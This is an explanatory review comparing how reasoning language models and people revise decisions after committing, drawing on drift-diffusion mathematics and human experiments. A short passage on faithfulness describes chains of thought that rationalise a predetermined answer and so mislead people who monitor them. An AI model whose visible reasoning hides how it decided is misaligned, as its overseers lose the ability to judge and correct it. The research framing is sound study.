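# Post-decision processing and change of mind in reasoning language models

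## What it means to decide before the reasoning ends

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outcomes), to write a long text called a chain of thought before it answers. On a mathematics problem, the chain of thought can run to thousands of words, and an answer often appears long before the end. People, too, sometimes settle on one option and then switch to another. Psychologists use the term post-decision processing for anything that affects a choice after a person first commits to it, and they have built experiments and mathematical models to study it. Researchers can similarly ask what the rest of a reasoning model's chain of thought does once the model has an answer.

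*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) contains a transcript that shows the problem well. A mid-sized DeepSeek model had to work out how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The model writes that each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, counts five digits and answers 20. It then writes "Wait, is that always the case?", adds a sentence of reassurance and repeats 20. After "But wait", it plans to convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288), so the number needs 19 bits. The model points out the conflict with 20, redoes the arithmetic behind the 19 with the same result, and suggests that leading zeros do not count. This explanation is right, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The model's final answer is 19, which is correct.

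One "wait" left the answer unchanged, and the next led the model to replace it. A second transcript, in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026), contains only the kind that leaves the answer unchanged. A smaller DeepSeek model converts 999 to base six by dividing repeatedly by six and reading the remainders backwards, which gives 4343. It converts 4343 back to decimal and gets 999. After "Wait, but hold on" it recounts the order of the remainders, repeats the divisions, derives the number again from powers of six, tries converting through binary, and answers 4343. The model used about four fifths of the text to derive an answer it already had.

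Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether the rechecking it does after deciding on an answer tests that answer. A check that could have failed but passed looks the same in the text as one that could not have failed.

### How the text feeds back into the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Once the model has written "20 bits" in its chain of thought, those words are input to every later step. The same is true of "But wait", which makes a recheck a likely continuation.

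The model generates its final answer by this same procedure, so text late in the reasoning could change the answer, but it may have little effect.

The picking is also partly random, so a single trace is only one of many the model could have produced. When Bogdan and colleagues restarted their model just before the plan to convert to decimal, one new continuation began "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" and reached the right answer, while another began "Let me think about the conversion process" and reached a wrong one.

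In forced answering, researchers cut off a model's reasoning partway and make it answer at once, to find out what it would answer at that point. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, do this after every sentence by inserting the marker that closes the model's thinking and adding "Therefore, the final answer is". They point out that the added words push the model to commit when it might have gone on deliberating. The method measures the answer the model gives if it stops now, which may differ from the one it would reach by continuing. In the base-16 trace, the plan to convert to decimal turns the model towards 19, but right after that sentence the model has not yet converted anything. Forced answering at that point misses the importance of the plan, as Bogdan and colleagues note.

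Researchers can use a probe without interrupting the model's reasoning. As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these activations, in this case the model's eventual answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, so its probe takes the activations up to any point in the text and gives a probability for each of the four options.

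A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the coming answer, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, in which they add a chosen direction to the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) treats these as separate hypotheses, one that the activations represent the answer early and another that a feature causes the answer.

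### Commitment, change of mind and faithfulness

Commitment is the point at which a decision-maker has settled on an option. Experiments with people usually mark it by an act, such as pressing a key or starting to move a hand towards a target. A model performs no such act partway through its chain of thought, so each research team has to choose a marker. Different markers place commitment at different points, and the base-16 trace shows how far apart those points are.

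- Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, look at the writing itself and take the first line that offers a candidate answer. That is the line with 5 × 4 = 20.
- Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, take the first point at which forced answering gives the correct answer. In symbols, c = min{t : F(x, y₁…yₜ) = a*}, where x is the problem, y₁…yₜ the first t steps, F the forced answer and a* the correct one. By this marker the model never commits to 20 at all, because 20 is wrong.
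- Scalena and colleagues compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer, right or wrong, and place the boundary at the sentence that brings the largest single rise in confidence. A confident answer that differs from the final one is a "mid-guess". The 20 would be a mid-guess, provided the model's confidence in it passed their threshold, which lies halfway between its confidence with no reasoning and with all of it.
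- *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) has the strictest rule: an early correct answer does not count if any later one is wrong. After reaching 19 the model writes 5 × 4 = 20 once more and then "So, which is correct?" If a forced answer slipped back to 20 there, commitment would come only after that.

The strictest rule defines commitment as the point after which the answer holds, so reporting that no answer changes after commitment only repeats the definition. A change of mind here means replacing the option the decision-maker *first* committed to with another. To look for one, a researcher has to mark the first option the model settled on, even if it was wrong. People can still disagree about which option that is, since someone who regards the 20 as a passing guess will say that the model was still deciding when it wrote "But wait".

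Researchers also classify rechecks by outcome. Kang and colleagues call the text between two candidate answers confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if it changes from wrong to right. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses "corrective" more broadly, for any recheck that fixes an error, even a small arithmetic slip whose correction doesn't change the final answer, so counts based on the two definitions are not comparable. The word "wait" alone doesn't identify the kind of recheck either. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) call it a "rethink" wait when it comes before the sharpest jump in the probability of the answer and a "recall" wait when it comes after.

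Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. Parekh and Goyal separate three properties that people often conflate under that name. Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. Logical faithfulness concerns whether the written premises entail the answer, and causal faithfulness concerns whether the visible steps caused the computation behind the answer. For example, a valid proof followed by a long restatement is logically faithful but temporally unfaithful.

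Faithfulness is also different from quality. If researchers plant a mistake in a model's written reasoning and the model still answers correctly, most users will be pleased with the answer, but the reasoning does not explain it.

Many safety proposals rely on people or other models reading chains of thought to catch bad intentions or flawed logic. Boppana and colleagues warn that if a model settles on an answer long before its text shows it, these readers may not notice that it has decided, and may misjudge how sure it was and why it chose that answer.

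### Four accounts of the text after commitment

There are four accounts of what further writing does once a model has settled on an answer. They differ most over what happens when strong evidence against that answer appears.

Under balanced integration, each consideration moves the decision according to its strength, whichever side it favours and whether or not the model has already committed to an answer. Strong contrary evidence should overturn the answer, and weaker contrary evidence should at least lower the model's confidence in it.

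Biased integration also weighs evidence, but with a bias towards the standing answer that can take two forms. A starting-point bias gives the standing answer a fixed head start, after which equally strong evidence for and against it gets equal weight. A gain bias gives evidence for the standing answer more weight than equally strong evidence against it. In both cases, contrary evidence can still change the answer, but more of it has to accumulate first.

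A third possibility is that the model checks its first answer and can still change it, but seldom does. The checks rarely find an error, either because the first answer is usually right or because the check repeats the method that produced the answer and so repeats its mistake. When a check does find a plain contradiction, the answer changes. This account overlaps with balanced integration, but a check either passes or fails, so minor doubts should have little effect. Under balanced integration, the model would adjust a little for each one.

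Finally, the text may be rationalisation, which means that it gives reasons for an answer that other causes have fixed and that those reasons could not have changed. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that a model constructs backwards to justify a predetermined answer, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* calls such an answer "pre-committed". If the text is rationalisation, strong contrary evidence should not change the answer, and the model should ignore the evidence or explain it away. An early answer is not enough to establish rationalisation, because one answer may be the most likely from the first word and later reasoning could still change it.

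Invented numbers make the predictions easier to compare. Suppose the model's odds are 4 to 1 in favour of 20 bits when it reaches a calculation that favours 19. A balanced weigher multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the starting-point bias raises the initial odds to 16 to 1, while the gain bias makes contrary evidence count at half strength, which means taking the square root of its strength because evidence multiplies the odds.

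| Account | Evidence of 16 to 1 for 19 | Evidence of 256 to 1 for 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced integration | 4 to 1 for 19 | 64 to 1 for 19 |
| Starting-point bias | even | 16 to 1 for 19 |
| Gain bias | even | 4 to 1 for 19 |
| Checking, if the check meets the evidence | answer changes to 19 | answer changes to 19 |
| Checking, if the check misses it | 4 to 1 for 20 | 4 to 1 for 20 |
| Rationalisation | 4 to 1 for 20 | 4 to 1 for 20 |

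The two biases give the same result when the evidence is 16 to 1, so an experimenter has to vary the strength of the evidence to tell them apart. A check that misses the evidence also looks the same as rationalisation. Counting revisions in ordinary traces therefore cannot distinguish these cases, and an experimenter has to make sure that the contrary evidence reaches the model.

The base-16 trace does not fit a rationalisation of 20, since the model gave up that answer. It is harder to tell whether the model weighed 20 and 19 evenly. It answered its first doubt about 20 with one sentence of reassurance, but spent eighteen sentences rechecking 19 when that answer appeared. This could be a bias towards the existing answer or ordinary caution about a surprising result. The trace is also not typical, because Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves between a quarter and three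 quarters of the time, where one would expect answers to change.

### New evidence and reworked evidence

Much of the theory behind these accounts comes from experiments on perception, in which a participant might watch a cloud of moving dots and report whether most of them drift left or right. In the standard account, the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound and triggers the choice. To explain changes of mind, theorists let the accumulation continue after the choice. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) explains that this later accumulation can use sensory signals that were still on their way when the person responded, or further evidence supplied by the experimenter. The paper's everyday example is a driver who reads a road sign differently after getting closer to it.

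A model usually receives no new evidence while it is thinking, unless it searches the web or runs code. It reworks what it already has, which is the prompt, the knowledge stored in its network during training and the text it has written. Converting 66666 to decimal added no information that the problem did not already imply, but the model could not use the 19 as a reason against 20 until it had done the calculation. Reworking existing information can therefore serve the same purpose as new evidence.

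Successive glimpses of moving dots are partly independent, but a model's first answer and its recheck come from the same network. A false belief that led to the answer is therefore likely to affect the recheck too, and five agreeing checks may provide little more evidence than one. In the base-six trace, repeating the same divisions adds almost no evidence, while converting 4343 back to decimal is a real test because it uses a different calculation.

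The model also writes its own evidence, so a bias towards the answer it has already chosen can affect both whether it produces a counterargument and how much weight it gives one. No experimenter sets the strength of the evidence in an undisturbed chain of thought, as one does in a dot experiment by changing how many dots move together.

The closest human parallel is a task in which the evidence stops before the response. Atiya and colleagues built such a task. Participants watched moving dots for 800 milliseconds and were instructed to answer only after the dots vanished, by moving a mouse cursor to one of two targets. If a participant followed those instructions and reversed course halfway to a target, they could use only the information already in their brain once the last signals from the eye had arrived.

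## Mathematical models of decisions that continue after commitment

The drift-diffusion equation gives the speed and accuracy of a first choice. If evidence keeps accumulating after that choice, the same equation also gives how often a decision-maker who uses all the later evidence should change an answer, and this frequency is low.

### From noisy evidence to a first choice

For the moving-dots task, the model keeps one running total, x, which rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". In each short interval dt the total changes by

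dx = v dt + s dW

The drift v is the average evidence gained per unit of time. It is positive if the dots move right and negative if they move left, and its size grows with the share of dots that move together. The term dW is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and s sets the size of this noise. If nothing stopped the process, x would have a mean of vt and a standard deviation of s√t after time t. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so the sign of x becomes more reliable with time.

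The participant chooses "right" when x reaches an upper bound, +B, and "left" when it reaches a lower bound, −B. The total begins at a starting point x₀, which is zero for someone with no reason to favour either side. If x₀ is zero and the dots move right, then

probability that the first choice is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vB/s²))

mean decision time = (B/v) tanh(vB/s²)

Both results appear in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, a survey of choice models by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006). With v = 0.5, s = 1 and B = 2, in arbitrary units, the first choice is right 88.1% of the time and takes 3.0 time units on average. Raising the bound to 3 increases accuracy to 95.3% and the average time to 5.4 units. The bound therefore sets the participant's trade-off between speed and accuracy.

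The total x can also be read as a belief. Consider an observer who knows the size of v and the noise s, and who thinks both directions equally likely beforehand. An increment dx comes from a normal distribution with variance s² dt, centred on v dt if the dots move right and on −v dt if they move left. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities is

[(dx + v dt)² − (dx − v dt)²] / (2s² dt) = 2v dx/s²

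The increments sum to log-odds of 2vx/s² in favour of "right". In the example 2v/s² equals 1, so x is itself the log-odds. At the bound of 2, the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88.1%. This matches the share of first choices that are correct, as it should for an observer whose beliefs are accurate.

Bogacz and colleagues explain that the model is the continuous version of the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical test from the Second World War. No other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, so the model is a standard of good reasoning as well as a description of behaviour.

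The conversion to log-odds fails if the observer doesn't know how strong the evidence is. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* (Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget, 2014) shows that when difficulty varies from trial to trial, the belief at a fixed bound depends on how long x took to get there. A slow arrival suggests weak evidence, and x is more likely to reach the wrong bound when the evidence is weak. For example, let the drift be 1 on half of the trials and 0.25 on the other half, with the bound still at 2. A participant who reaches the bound after one time unit should be 90% sure, but one who needs six should be only 77% sure. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* models the decision as a race between two totals, one for each option, and confidence again depends on decision time as well as on the gap between the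 totals.

### Letting the total run on

In the standard model, all choices of the same difficulty occur at the same level of evidence. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, point out that the model therefore predicts equal confidence in all of them, whereas people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The model also doesn't explain why people change their minds.

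In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) estimated how much evidence is still being processed when a person responds. Participants viewed dots that vanished as soon as their hand began to move. It took 300–400 milliseconds in total for information to get from the eye to the decision and from the decision to the hand, so dots shown in the final 300–400 milliseconds could affect only what happened after the first choice.

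In their extended model, x continues from the bound it has just hit. If it moves toward the opposite side and reaches a "change-of-mind" bound before a deadline, the participant reverses the choice; otherwise, the choice stands. The only parameters this adds to the standard model are the position of the new bound and the time until the deadline.

Under a simpler rule that makes full use of the later evidence, x runs for four more time units after the first choice, and its sign then determines the final choice. With the same values as before, drift raises x by 2 on average in that time, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. After a correct first choice, x starts at 2 and ends around 4, so it rarely finishes below zero. After a wrong first choice, x starts at −2 and ends around zero, so it has an even chance of finishing on the correct side.

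| First choice | Share of trials | Chance of a change | Changes as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% (right to wrong) |
| Wrong | 11.9% | 50% | 6.0% (wrong to right) |

This decision-maker changes only about 8% of its choices, even though it weighs all the evidence fully and has no bias toward its first answer. Accuracy rises from 88.1% to 92.0%. With a first bound of 3 instead of 2, only 2% of choices would change. A low rate of revision therefore does not by itself show that later processing is rationalisation.

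Wrong first answers are more informative, because full integration overturns half of them in this example and rationalisation would overturn none. Yeung and Summerfield explain that corrections outnumber new mistakes because the drift still points towards the correct answer, so it moves x further from zero after a right choice and back towards zero after a wrong one. They quote the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, who compared the process to a committee that reaches a decision before all the votes are in.

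Continuing for a fixed time is an inefficient way to become more accurate if collecting evidence takes effort. A first bound of 2.45 would also have given 92.0% accuracy, for about one extra time unit on average instead of four, because a fixed extension continues even when x is already far past the bound. A participant needs no further effort to collect evidence already in the nervous system, but a reasoning model has to generate every further step, so a long recheck after an early answer is harder to justify on these grounds.

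### Asking for more than a change of sign

Now suppose the decision-maker switches only if x ends at least 1 unit beyond zero on the opposite side, so a first choice of "right" changes only if x finishes at or below −1. Incorrect first choices now change 31% of the time and correct ones 0.6%, which lowers the overall rate of changes to 4.2% and final accuracy to 91.2%. Accuracy falls because the decision-maker sticks with "right" in cases such as x = −0.5, where "left" is more likely to be correct.

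People seem to do something like this. Resulaj and colleagues found that the sign rule predicted too many changes, and the best-fitting bound lay beyond zero for all three of their participants. Their rule differs slightly from the one in the example because x only has to touch the new bound once before the deadline. With a bound at −1 and four time units, their rule gives 7.1% changes instead of 4.2%, so bounds under the two rules are not directly comparable.

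Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, suspected that participants demanded extra evidence before changing their minds because they were saving effort. Redirecting a moving arm takes energy, and later turns take more. When switching takes effort, it is reasonable to keep an answer that is slightly less likely to be right. Reluctance to change therefore does not prove that people weigh evidence in a biased way, unless changing is known to take no effort.

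Burk and colleagues also note that the model is hard to fit, because a demanding bound with a long deadline can produce as many changes of mind as a lenient bound with a short one. In the worked example, using the sign of x after only two time units gives 4.4% changes, close to the 4.2% from the stricter rule after four. The difference depends on the strength of the evidence. With no drift, the short deadline gives more changes than the strict rule (7.9% against 6.7%), but with a drift of 1 it gives fewer (1.1% against 1.3%). An experimenter therefore needs several levels of difficulty to tell which rule a person follows. Even with six levels, Burk and colleagues could not tell whether greater effort had changed the bound, the deadline or both, partly because their participants seldom changed their minds.

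### Confidence after the choice, and a limit of the model

A change of mind is all or nothing, but the same running total can also account for degrees of confidence. In the two-stage model that Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer published in 2010, x triggers the choice when it reaches a bound, then keeps accumulating until the person rates their confidence. The rating depends on the value of x at that point. In the worked example, every first choice is made at a belief of 88.1%. Four time units later, x averages 4 after a right choice, equivalent to a belief of 98%, and zero after a wrong one, equivalent to 50%. The model explains why people are more confident when they are right, and it allows a person to lose confidence without switching.

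*Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks* derives the principle behind this model from Bayes' rule. If the strength of evidence doesn't vary between trials, only evidence still being processed at the time of the choice can make confidence ratings differ, because the evidence already accumulated always adds up to the same bound.

Late signals do not explain every change of mind. In the task where participants had to wait for the dots to vanish, Atiya and colleagues observed changes of mind in 3% of trials. Of these changes, 72% came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots had vanished, too late for signals still in transit to have caused them. The changes also tended to follow slow first responses, whereas earlier studies had linked them to fast ones. To explain these patterns, Atiya and colleagues simulated a circuit in which one group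 of neurons tracks uncertainty. When neither option is clearly ahead, this group excites both equally, which sharpens the competition between them and sometimes lets the trailing option overtake. The simulation reproduces the main patterns in their data, but this does not establish that the brain contains such a circuit.

Resulaj and colleagues also say that a change of mind that depends on retrieving something from memory would need a more elaborate model. This limit applies to reasoning models too, but researchers can still use the diffusion model to estimate how much revision a given amount of new evidence should produce, whatever mechanism supplies it.

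### Starting-point bias and gain bias in the equations

A preference for the current answer can enter the model in two places. Suppose the first choice was "right", so x is at +B.

Under a starting-point bias, accumulation resumes from B + b instead of B, and the equation dx = v dt + s dW stays the same. Under a gain bias, accumulation resumes from B, but the drift changes:

dx = (1 + h)v dt + s dW if the evidence favours the choice

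dx = (1 − h)v dt + s dW if the evidence opposes it

Here h is between 0 and 1, and the noise is unchanged. If the first choice is "left", the starting-point bias moves x to −B − b, and the gain rule is the same.

After a time T, the head start still shifts x by b. The gain bias shifts it by h|v|T, which depends on both the strength of the evidence and how long it lasts. When b = h|v|T, the two biases give x the same mean and spread. In the worked example, this happens with b = 1 and h = 0.5, since h|v|T = 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. Both biases then overturn 31% of wrong first choices and 0.6% of right ones, or 4.2% of all first choices.

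The stricter rule gives the same results, because moving the starting point 1 unit away from zero has the same effect as moving the criterion 1 unit beyond zero. Testing at one level of evidence therefore cannot distinguish between a head start, a gain bias and a reluctance to switch, even with more trials, because the predicted rates are identical.

Varying the strength of the later evidence distinguishes the two biases. The table gives the probability of a change of mind after four time units, when x starts at 2, the bound for the standing answer, and the experimenter sets how strongly the new evidence opposes that answer.

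| Drift against the first choice | No bias | Starting-point bias (b = 1) | Gain bias (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% | 50% |

The head start affects choices even when the new evidence is pure noise, although strong evidence largely overcomes it. The gain bias has no effect when the evidence is pure noise, but it reduces the influence of strong evidence more than the head start does. A head start and a stricter criterion predict the same changes in every row, so an experimenter would need a measure other than choices, perhaps confidence, to tell them apart. A person with a head start has more confidence in the standing answer, while a person who dislikes switching may admit that the other answer is more likely.

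Response times can also help distinguish the biases, because a head start has its full effect at once while a gain bias builds up. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, therefore fitted response times as well as choices. Participants judged a sample of moving dots, then saw a second sample moving in the same direction and chose again. The researchers compared ten versions of the diffusion model on data from 23 people. In the best version, high confidence in the first choice shifted both the starting point and the drift towards that choice, with the larger effect on the drift.

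Their drift equation adds a term for the first choice to the drift, whereas the gain rule above multiplies the evidence. The added term pushes x towards the standing answer by the same amount however strong the new evidence is. At a fixed duration it would therefore look the same as a head start in every row of the table, and only response times or a change of duration could distinguish the two.

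Starting the accumulation of evidence closer to one option can be justified. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* uses Bayes' rule to express the final log-odds as the prior log-odds plus the log-odds from the evidence, so prior information should set the starting point. In the worked example, someone with good reason to think "right" is e times as likely as "left" should start at x₀ = 1. After a first choice, the evidence for that choice justifies a lead of B, and only the extra b lacks support. Rollwage and colleagues similarly say of their own results that a confident person may have gathered more evidence, so starting nearer the bound could be reasonable, but that giving later evidence less weight because it disagrees is a clear case of confirmation bias.

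There is one more way for an early lead to protect itself. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, which Bogacz and colleagues compare with drift-diffusion, the drift depends on x:

dx = (λx + v) dt + s dW

When λ is positive, the λx term pushes x further from zero, and early evidence counts for more than late evidence. For example, if λ = 0.25 and x = −2, on the side of the wrong answer, this term contributes −0.5 per time unit. That cancels a true drift of 0.5, so x stays at −2 on average even though the evidence is still arriving at full strength. When λ is negative, x decays toward zero and recent evidence counts for more.

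### Why rational belief has no predictable direction

All these biases change how belief moves over time, and probability theory puts a strict limit on how it may move. Take one particular answer and let A be the event that it is right. Let Iₜ be everything the decision-maker knows at time t, and let pₜ = P(A | Iₜ) be their belief. The law of total expectation states that if one averages a better-informed expectation over everything one might learn, the result is the expectation one has now. A probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, so the law applies to belief directly. Provided the decision-maker forgets nothing between t and t + 1,

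E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[P(A | Iₜ₊₁) | Iₜ] = P(A | Iₜ) = pₜ

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A rational belief has this property. It can change a lot, but nobody with the same information can predict which way it will move on average.

For example, a decision-maker might be 80% sure of an answer and about to check it. Right answers pass the check 90% of the time, and wrong answers pass 30% of the time. The answer will pass with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and belief will then rise to 92.3%. With probability 0.22 it will fail, and belief will drop to 36.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, the small gain and the large loss cancel, so the expected belief after the check is still 80%.

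If the decision-maker could foresee that belief in the answer would rise to an average of 85% after the check, the reasons for expecting that rise would already be reasons to believe the answer more, and the belief should be 85% now. Predictable movement in belief is therefore a sign of error, and its direction is a clue to which error. Suppose a gain bias halves the effect of a failed check, measured in log-odds. Belief after a failure is then 60% instead of 36%, so the decision-maker keeps the answer. Average belief after the check is 85%, so belief drifts upwards over many such cases.

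A starting-point bias has the opposite effect once it is in place, because new evidence that is weighed fairly gradually reduces the excess confidence. Suppose the decision-maker holds odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence supports only 4 to 1, so belief starts at 94% although such answers are right 80% of the time. Belief then rises to 98% after a pass or falls to 70% after a failure, and averages 92%. The predictable rise happened earlier, when the act of choosing lifted belief from 80% to 94%.

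Counting the same evidence twice also makes belief rise predictably. If a check repeats the earlier steps exactly and is certain to give the same result, its outcome is already part of Iₜ, so belief should not change. A model whose confidence rose each time it repeated the base-six divisions would be treating the repetition as new evidence.

The Martingale Score tests language models for this property. Such a test has to use the probability of one fixed answer, because the property does not hold for the probability of whichever answer is currently ahead, which should rise as evidence comes in. In the worked example, average belief in the first choice stays at 88.1% over the four extra time units, while the chance that the favoured answer is right rises to 92.0%. The property does not hold for log-odds either. Average log-odds for the first choice climb from 2 to 3.5 over the same period,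 although the decision-maker is perfectly rational.

An experimenter who knows the correct answer can predict that belief in a right choice will tend to rise and belief in a wrong one to fall. The participant doesn't have that information, so this pattern doesn't show a fault in their reasoning. Drugowitsch and colleagues describe how experimenters can make the same mistake when they sort trials by difficulty. In the earlier case with drifts of 1 and 0.25, participants who stop at a bound of 2 are right on 98% of easy trials and 73% of hard ones. They cannot tell which kind of trial they are in, so a rational belief at the bound always lies between 73% and 92%. When the trials are sorted by difficulty, participants look underconfident on every easy trial and overconfident on every hard one, even though their average belief across all trials equals their accuracy.

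Passing a martingale test is weak evidence of good reasoning. A decision-maker who settles on 80% confidence and ignores everything afterwards would pass, because a constant belief is a martingale. Rationalisation with unchanging confidence would pass for the same reason. To distinguish it from balanced integration, a researcher also has to show that belief moves when informative evidence arrives.

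## Experiments on changes of mind in people

If people keep using evidence after they choose, they should change few answers, and most of the changes should correct mistakes. Testing this requires a record of both the first and final choices. A single key press records only one choice, so several groups have had people answer by moving a hand or a mouse, which gives them time to reverse direction. Others ask for a choice, show more evidence and then ask again.

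### Turning back in the middle of a movement

Resulaj and colleagues had three people watch a patch of moving dots for up to two seconds, then answer by pushing a robotic handle to a target 20 centimetres away, on the left or the right. The dots vanished when the hand left its starting circle, and the push had to take between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds. The share of dots moving together, called the coherence, varied at random from 0% to 51.2%. Each person practised for at least 500 trials and then completed 1,500.

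On most trials the hand went straight to a target. On some it started towards one target and then curved to the other, and the researchers counted a change of mind if the path went far enough onto the side away from the final target. To check this measure, they ran 400 trials in which every dot moved the same way, which left little doubt about the direction. They found only two changes of mind, both obvious lapses.

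In the main experiment, more changes of mind corrected errors than caused them, and all three participants were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start. Corrections were most common at intermediate coherence, because weak motion rarely supplies enough late evidence to overturn an error and very strong motion rarely produces one.

Resulaj and colleagues attribute the improvement to the last dots before the movement, which came too late for the first choice but in time to revise it. They tested this using the random fluctuations in the displays. Even when a tenth of the dots move right together, the random motion of the rest makes the display look more rightward at some moments than at others. The researchers measured how strongly each moment favoured left or right, subtracted the average for displays of the same direction and coherence, and compared the remainder with the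 person's choices. Across all trials, early fluctuations tended to favour the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little relation to it. On trials with a change of mind, the late fluctuations tended to favour the final choice.

This result counts against two other explanations. A person might go back over the early evidence in memory, or might correct a slip of the hand. Neither explains why the last few dots would favour the new answer.

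Participants in the first experiment chose when to respond, so the pattern might have depended on how they traded speed against accuracy. In a second experiment, three participants, including two from the first, heard a series of beeps and had to start moving on the fourth. They still based their first choice on early dots and used later ones to revise it. When two participants repeated the original task more slowly, their first choices were more accurate and they changed fewer of them, as the diffusion model predicts for a higher first bound.

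Each of the three participants completed enough trials to be treated as a separate experiment, which is enough to establish the effect in trained observers, but three people are too few to show how much people differ. *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* tested 14 participants using an ordinary mouse and added displays with four possible directions. These participants also occasionally reversed their choices in every condition, sometimes switching to the diagonally opposite target.

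### Effort and confidence

Changing one's mind in these tasks takes physical effort, and Burk and colleagues varied the amount. They set the targets at angles of 15, 30 or 45 degrees, so switching took a longer detour at wider angles. In a fourth condition, the targets stayed at 15 degrees but the handle resisted movement across the gap between them. A small virtual wedge in front of the starting point made the hand pass to one side, which gave a clear record of the first choice. After weeks of training, four people each completed at least 2,000 trials per condition.

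The four participants changed their minds in 1–5% of trials when the angle between the targets was narrowest. Three of them did so less often when the targets were farther apart, by 90% in the most extreme case, while the fourth showed no reliable trend. The resisting force had no significant effect, perhaps because it was too weak. First choices were about equally fast and accurate in every condition, so the extra effort seems to have affected only what happened afterwards.

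The reason for the drop is less clear. In their abstract, Burk and colleagues attribute it to participants needing more evidence to switch and spending less time considering whether to do so. But in their results, they say participants at 45 degrees needed less evidence but stopped sooner.

A count of reversals misses cases in which a person loses confidence in an answer without changing it. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg and colleagues (2016) used four targets to record both reversals and changes in confidence. The left and right targets represented the direction of motion, and their top and bottom positions represented two levels of confidence, so one movement of the handle reported both judgements. The dots again vanished when the hand moved. Four people each completed between 5,000 and 9,000 trials.

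Participants changed direction, confidence or both in 2.0–8.8% of trials, and each of them revised confidence more often than direction. The dots shown just before the movement tended to favour the initial choice when confidence rose and the other direction when it fell. They favoured the other direction even more strongly when a participant reversed the choice. This graded pattern fits integration better than a pass-or-fail check.

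All four participants were nevertheless reluctant to change their minds. In van den Berg and colleagues' fitted model, they reversed direction only when the total evidence favoured the other side by some margin. Moving from low to high confidence also took more evidence than choosing high confidence at the outset. Effort may explain some of this reluctance.

The timing of a confidence report also affects how well it distinguishes right first choices from wrong ones. The researchers compared the first and final reports, and the final reports did better in 18 of 19 comparisons. By the final report, participants had drawn on a few hundred milliseconds more of the same evidence. An experimenter who asked about confidence only after the choice might wrongly conclude that confidence and choice come from separate processes.

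### More evidence after the choice

Signals in transit run out in under half a second, but experimenters can give people evidence for longer by leaving the dots on the screen. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to prepare for surgery. The patients had six seconds to answer by moving a mouse to one of two corners of the screen, and the researchers told them to start moving only once they had decided. On average they began to move after 1.4 seconds and clicked after 2.9 seconds, so they could watch the dots for about a second and a half after their first choice.

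The first mouse movement pointed to the final answer in 90.4% of trials, and the researchers counted the other 9.6% as changes of mind. In some of these, the patient may have started moving while still undecided. Goueytes and colleagues think this unlikely because the patients were under no time pressure, but they accept that the decision probably kept developing throughout the mouse movement.

Activity in 41 of the 102 recording channels that responded to the dots climbed faster before quick decisions than before slow ones, as an accumulating total should. In the pre-supplementary motor area, a frontal region involved in planning movements, activity was related to confidence only before the first movement. In the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, activity remained related to confidence well after that movement.

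Before a change of mind, activity in both regions rose much as it did before a first choice, which suggests that the patients were making a second decision of the same kind. The evidence is weak because only 14 patients changed their minds more than ten times, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant when the researchers limited the analysis to the 41 channels that showed accumulation.

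If the display continues unbroken, the experimenter cannot vary the later evidence separately from the earlier evidence. *Neural mediators of changes of mind about perceptual decisions* (Fleming, van der Putten and Daw, 2018) split the display into two parts. Participants saw moving dots for 300 milliseconds and chose left or right. They then saw another 300 milliseconds of dots, with the same true direction as the first, and rated from 0% to 100% how likely their first choice was to be right. The motion in each part had one of three strengths, and a rating below 50% counted as a change of mind. Participants earned most by giving high ratings when their first choice was right and low ratings when it was wrong, so they had an incentive to admit mistakes.

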